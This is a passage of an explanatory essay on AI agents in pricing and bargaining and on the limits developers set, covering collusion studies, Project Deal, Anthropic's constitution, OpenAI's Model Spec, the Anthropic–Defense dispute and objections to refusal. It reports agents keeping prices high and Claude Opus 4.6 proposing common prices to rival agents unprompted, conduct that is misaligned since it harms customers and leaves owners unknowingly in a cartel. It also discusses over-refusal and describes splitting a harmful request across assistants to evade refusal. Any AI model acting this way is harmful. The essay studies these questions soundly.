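*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) also found that the information agents receive affects what customers pay. Agents that saw the full history of competitors' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high, even when the products were identical. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another. A regulator who read only an agent's instructions could miss this difference.

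Real competitors will often buy their AI from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four-seller markets using the cheapest models from four companies. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek's model. GPT-5 Nano captured none, but only because it set prices so high that it lost too many customers.

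Mixing the models didn't reliably lower prices, but it affected who gained. Models that priced a few cents below Gemini earned more than Gemini did. A firm's assistant can therefore raise prices across a whole market while most of the profit goes to the firm's competitors.

In all these tests, the agents could collude only by watching prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let agents talk to each other in a test it reported in February 2026. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked. Human managers who did this would generally be breaking competition law. Nobody had asked Claude to do it, so an owner could profit from a cartel without knowing about it.

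The sellers and customers in these experiments are simulated, while real shops face new competitors and customers who shop around. The rise in German petrol margins suggests that the problem can occur in real markets, though that case involved older software.

### Agents that bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Each agent could spend $100. The agents made 186 deals without consulting the employees, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

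For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable relative to the average price of about $20. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Opus users gained partly at the other side's expense, since each extra dollar for a seller is a dollar less for the buyer. But they also completed about two more deals each, and both sides can benefit from a deal that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

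People with the weaker agent didn't notice, and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with Opus did. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. The model mattered more than the user's attitude, so a greedy person with a poor agent may get worse deals than a generous person with a good one.

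Results from other tests are mixed on whether a better model always gets its user a better deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models negotiated better, and that the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of firms bargaining with suppliers, a more capable model acting for the buyer tended to split the gains evenly and didn't get the buyer the largest share. When the researchers tripled the amount at stake, the results shifted in the buyer's favour with two smaller models but hardly changed with the most advanced one.

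One explanation is that developers had trained the better model to be fair, or that it had learned fairness from its training data. If so, its users gave up some money without knowing it. Such an assistant already gives some weight to the other side's interests, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### What a developer can build

A developer could build an assistant that only tries to do what its user wants, or one that also obeys the law, gives some weight to other people's interests, or refuses particular tasks.

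Suppose the factory owner saves 100 by dumping waste, and the people downstream lose 300. A purely intent-aligned assistant helps him dump it. An assistant that gives other people's losses a fraction *w* of the weight it gives its user's gains helps only if 100 is more than 300*w*, so it objects once *w* exceeds one third. It can therefore prevent this harm without being impartial. But it needs a good estimate of the damage, and a user who wants help can lie about what is in the waste.

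Obeying the law is simpler and protects the people downstream if dumping is illegal. But it gives the dockers little protection, because their ruler can outlaw strikes. An absolute rule against helping to arrest strikers would protect them better, though it would also stop the assistant from helping to arrest a striker who had stabbed someone.

An AI agent can often be both loyal and restrained. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to keep a client's secrets from people who could use them against the client, while still telling the truth. For example, a buyer's agent can decline to reveal the most the buyer would pay without lying about it. But the researchers left out cases where the law requires disclosure, and they treated other people's welfare as a limit the agent may not cross. Their benchmark therefore doesn't test what an agent does when crossing that limit would profit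 the client.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), it ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness, and Anthropic uses it directly in training. Under the constitution, Claude should consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Getting a client $2.68 more for a ruby meets that standard, but organising a cartel is hard to reconcile with it, so a written rule is weak evidence of how a model will behave.

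The constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It argues that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work of those others. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or voters can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude must never help with the most extreme attempts, whatever the argument for them.

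OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those instructions override the user's. The rules forbid the assistant to help with mass surveillance, persecution, large-scale manipulation or eroding people's participation in civic life. They also say it shouldn't enforce law or morality on its own initiative. For example, it should decline to help a factory owner break the law, but it shouldn't decide on its own to report him.

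Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both reject pure intent alignment, and under their written rules their models would refuse to help a ruler persecute his opponents. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement, while OpenAI relies more on a ranking of whose instructions take priority. Anthropic's approach may deal better with new kinds of harm, but users will find it harder to predict. Neither set of rules would prevent most ordinary selfishness, such as driving a hard bargain with someone who has a less capable agent.

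### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a developer could hold a powerful government to such limits. The US Department of Defense had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department later insisted that it be free to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

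Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Officials replied that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that they had no interest in it. They also objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces could use a tool within the law.

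On 26 February 2026, Amodei refused to drop the two exclusions. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. After criticism, it made the wording more explicit a few days later. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures that month. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

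The surveillance Amodei described would be epistemic uplift for a state, much like the ruler's files on the dockers, though nobody has shown that the department planned any such surveillance. The dispute does show that a rule of obeying the law can be weak when new technology makes a legal purchase far more revealing than legislators expected, and that a government can make it very expensive for a developer to refuse.

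Anthropic imposed these limits by contract, so the dispute didn't test whether a model would refuse. The constitution may not provide a second safeguard, because Anthropic says some models it builds for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution. The department found another supplier within a day, although that supplier felt it had to promise a similar limit.

### Objections to refusal

One objection is that an assistant that refuses requests makes its developer a judge of everyone who uses it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are unelected, and they may mistake their own interests or politics for ethics. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that Anthropic's constitution seems to invite public review, but that it isn't yet clear whether reviewers will have any real authority to change it.

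Defenders of refusal can reply that a developer who builds an assistant that obeys everyone is also deciding who gets hurt. Accountants and lawyers refuse some clients without ruling over them. A refused user can still do the task himself if he has the time and skill. If the developer publishes its rules for refusing, people can at least argue about them.

The comparison with accountants is flawed because accountants decide separately. If a ruler's scheme needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 go along with it. If 20 copies of one model do the work instead, and there is a 10% chance that the model objects, there is a 90% chance that all 20 go along. This makes it more important for the model to have good limits, which strengthens the case for refusal, but it also means that one company's mistake can deny help to every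 user at once.

Critics also point out that users can switch to an assistant that refuses less. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, which its developer lets people download, and retrain it to refuse nothing. Köbis and colleagues found that people who could choose an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A developer whose assistant refuses too much could lose customers to a more permissive competitor.

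But if the unrestricted model is weaker, a user who switches to it will get worse results in everything else he uses it for, as people with Haiku did in Project Deal. Many selfish people also don't care enough to make an effort. In the dictator games, one extra click deterred many people, and downloading and retraining a model takes far more effort than that. Refusal is therefore likely to restrain a casual tax cheat more than a ruler, who has engineers and a great deal to gain, even though the ruler can do more harm.

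*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a slower version of the problem. Even if nobody's preferences change, an assistant with moral limits changes what its user can do, and therefore who prospers. Over time, the people who prosper become more common. If moral assistants were generous to both cheats and honest partners, cheats might do well and not want a moral assistant themselves. An assistant that stops cooperating with cheats avoids this. In Affonso's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its partner had cheated.

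The third objection is that assistants should not withhold information just because a user may be self-interested. An assistant can reasonably refuse to file a false tax return, but refusing to explain tax law treats an adult as a suspect. It also leaves people without knowledge they need to avoid causing harm by mistake. If Barnett is right that people will use aligned AI mostly for their own benefit, an assistant wary of selfish motives would be wary of nearly everyone.

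As a partial answer, the constitution recommends judging a type of request by everyone who is likely to make it. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, 999 of them gain 1 each from the answer, and one uses it to do harm. The assistant should answer if the harm is 500, because the honest users gain 999 in total, and refuse if the harm is 5,000. On this reasoning, an assistant should explain how competition law or crop forecasting works to anyone who asks, but refuse to rank 5,000 dockers by how likely they are to lead a strike, since few people have a harmless reason to want that list.

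A determined ruler can get around this by splitting the work between assistants. He can ask one which dockers travel together, saying that he is planning bus routes, and ask another which ones people listen to, saying that he needs safety officers. Each request looks reasonable, and he can combine the answers himself. To stop him, the assistants' developers would have to track what he asks across many conversations, which would mean watching their users more closely.
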